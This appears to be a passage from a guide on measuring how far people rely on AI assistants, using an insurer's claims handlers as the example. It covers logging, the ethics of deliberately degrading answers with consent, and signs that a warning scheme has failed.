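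The remaining replies count as acceptance, even if the user had looked the answer up elsewhere. The logs also don't record whether the answers were right, so researchers can't use them to calculate the share of wrong answers that users accepted. Questioning was unusually frequent in 14% of conversations about technical help and 5% of those about writing, so a change in what people use an assistant for could look like a change in how much they rely on it.

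An operator can test this better in its own software. The insurer can record the state, whether the signal appeared, whether the handler opened the policy, and whether they edited the draft, then grade a random sample of answers from each state. It should be careful with indirect signs of reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes copy-and-paste patterns among people who relied too much on the model to plan a trip, but also among people who did not.

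### Degrading a system on purpose

Deliberately giving people worse answers can harm them and anyone affected by their decisions. Jones and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and explained everything afterwards. Without such an explanation, people may go on believing the false answers.

A company can avoid most of the risk by using closed cases, so no planted error reaches a customer. It can tell staff that some practice sessions will contain faults without saying which. It should also promise not to use the results to judge individual handlers, who might otherwise check everything throughout the test.

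On live work, the insurer can wait for the system to degrade on its own and vary only whether handlers see a warning. Withholding the warning from some handlers is easier to defend while nobody knows whether it helps, but it should be limited to questions where mistakes are easy to correct. Handlers working on urgent or expensive claims should always see the warning.

### Signs that a scheme has failed

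- Handlers accept fewer answers in both states, by about the same amount.
- They open the policy more often but catch no more errors, perhaps because they are rushing.
- The share of wrong answers accepted falls in the first week and is back at its old level by the sixth. Too many false alarms could cause this.
- Handlers keep rejecting right answers long after the system has recovered.
- Trust scores fall during degraded periods, but handlers use the answers as before.
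- The insurer can't say how many wrong answers its handlers accepted in the degraded state last month.
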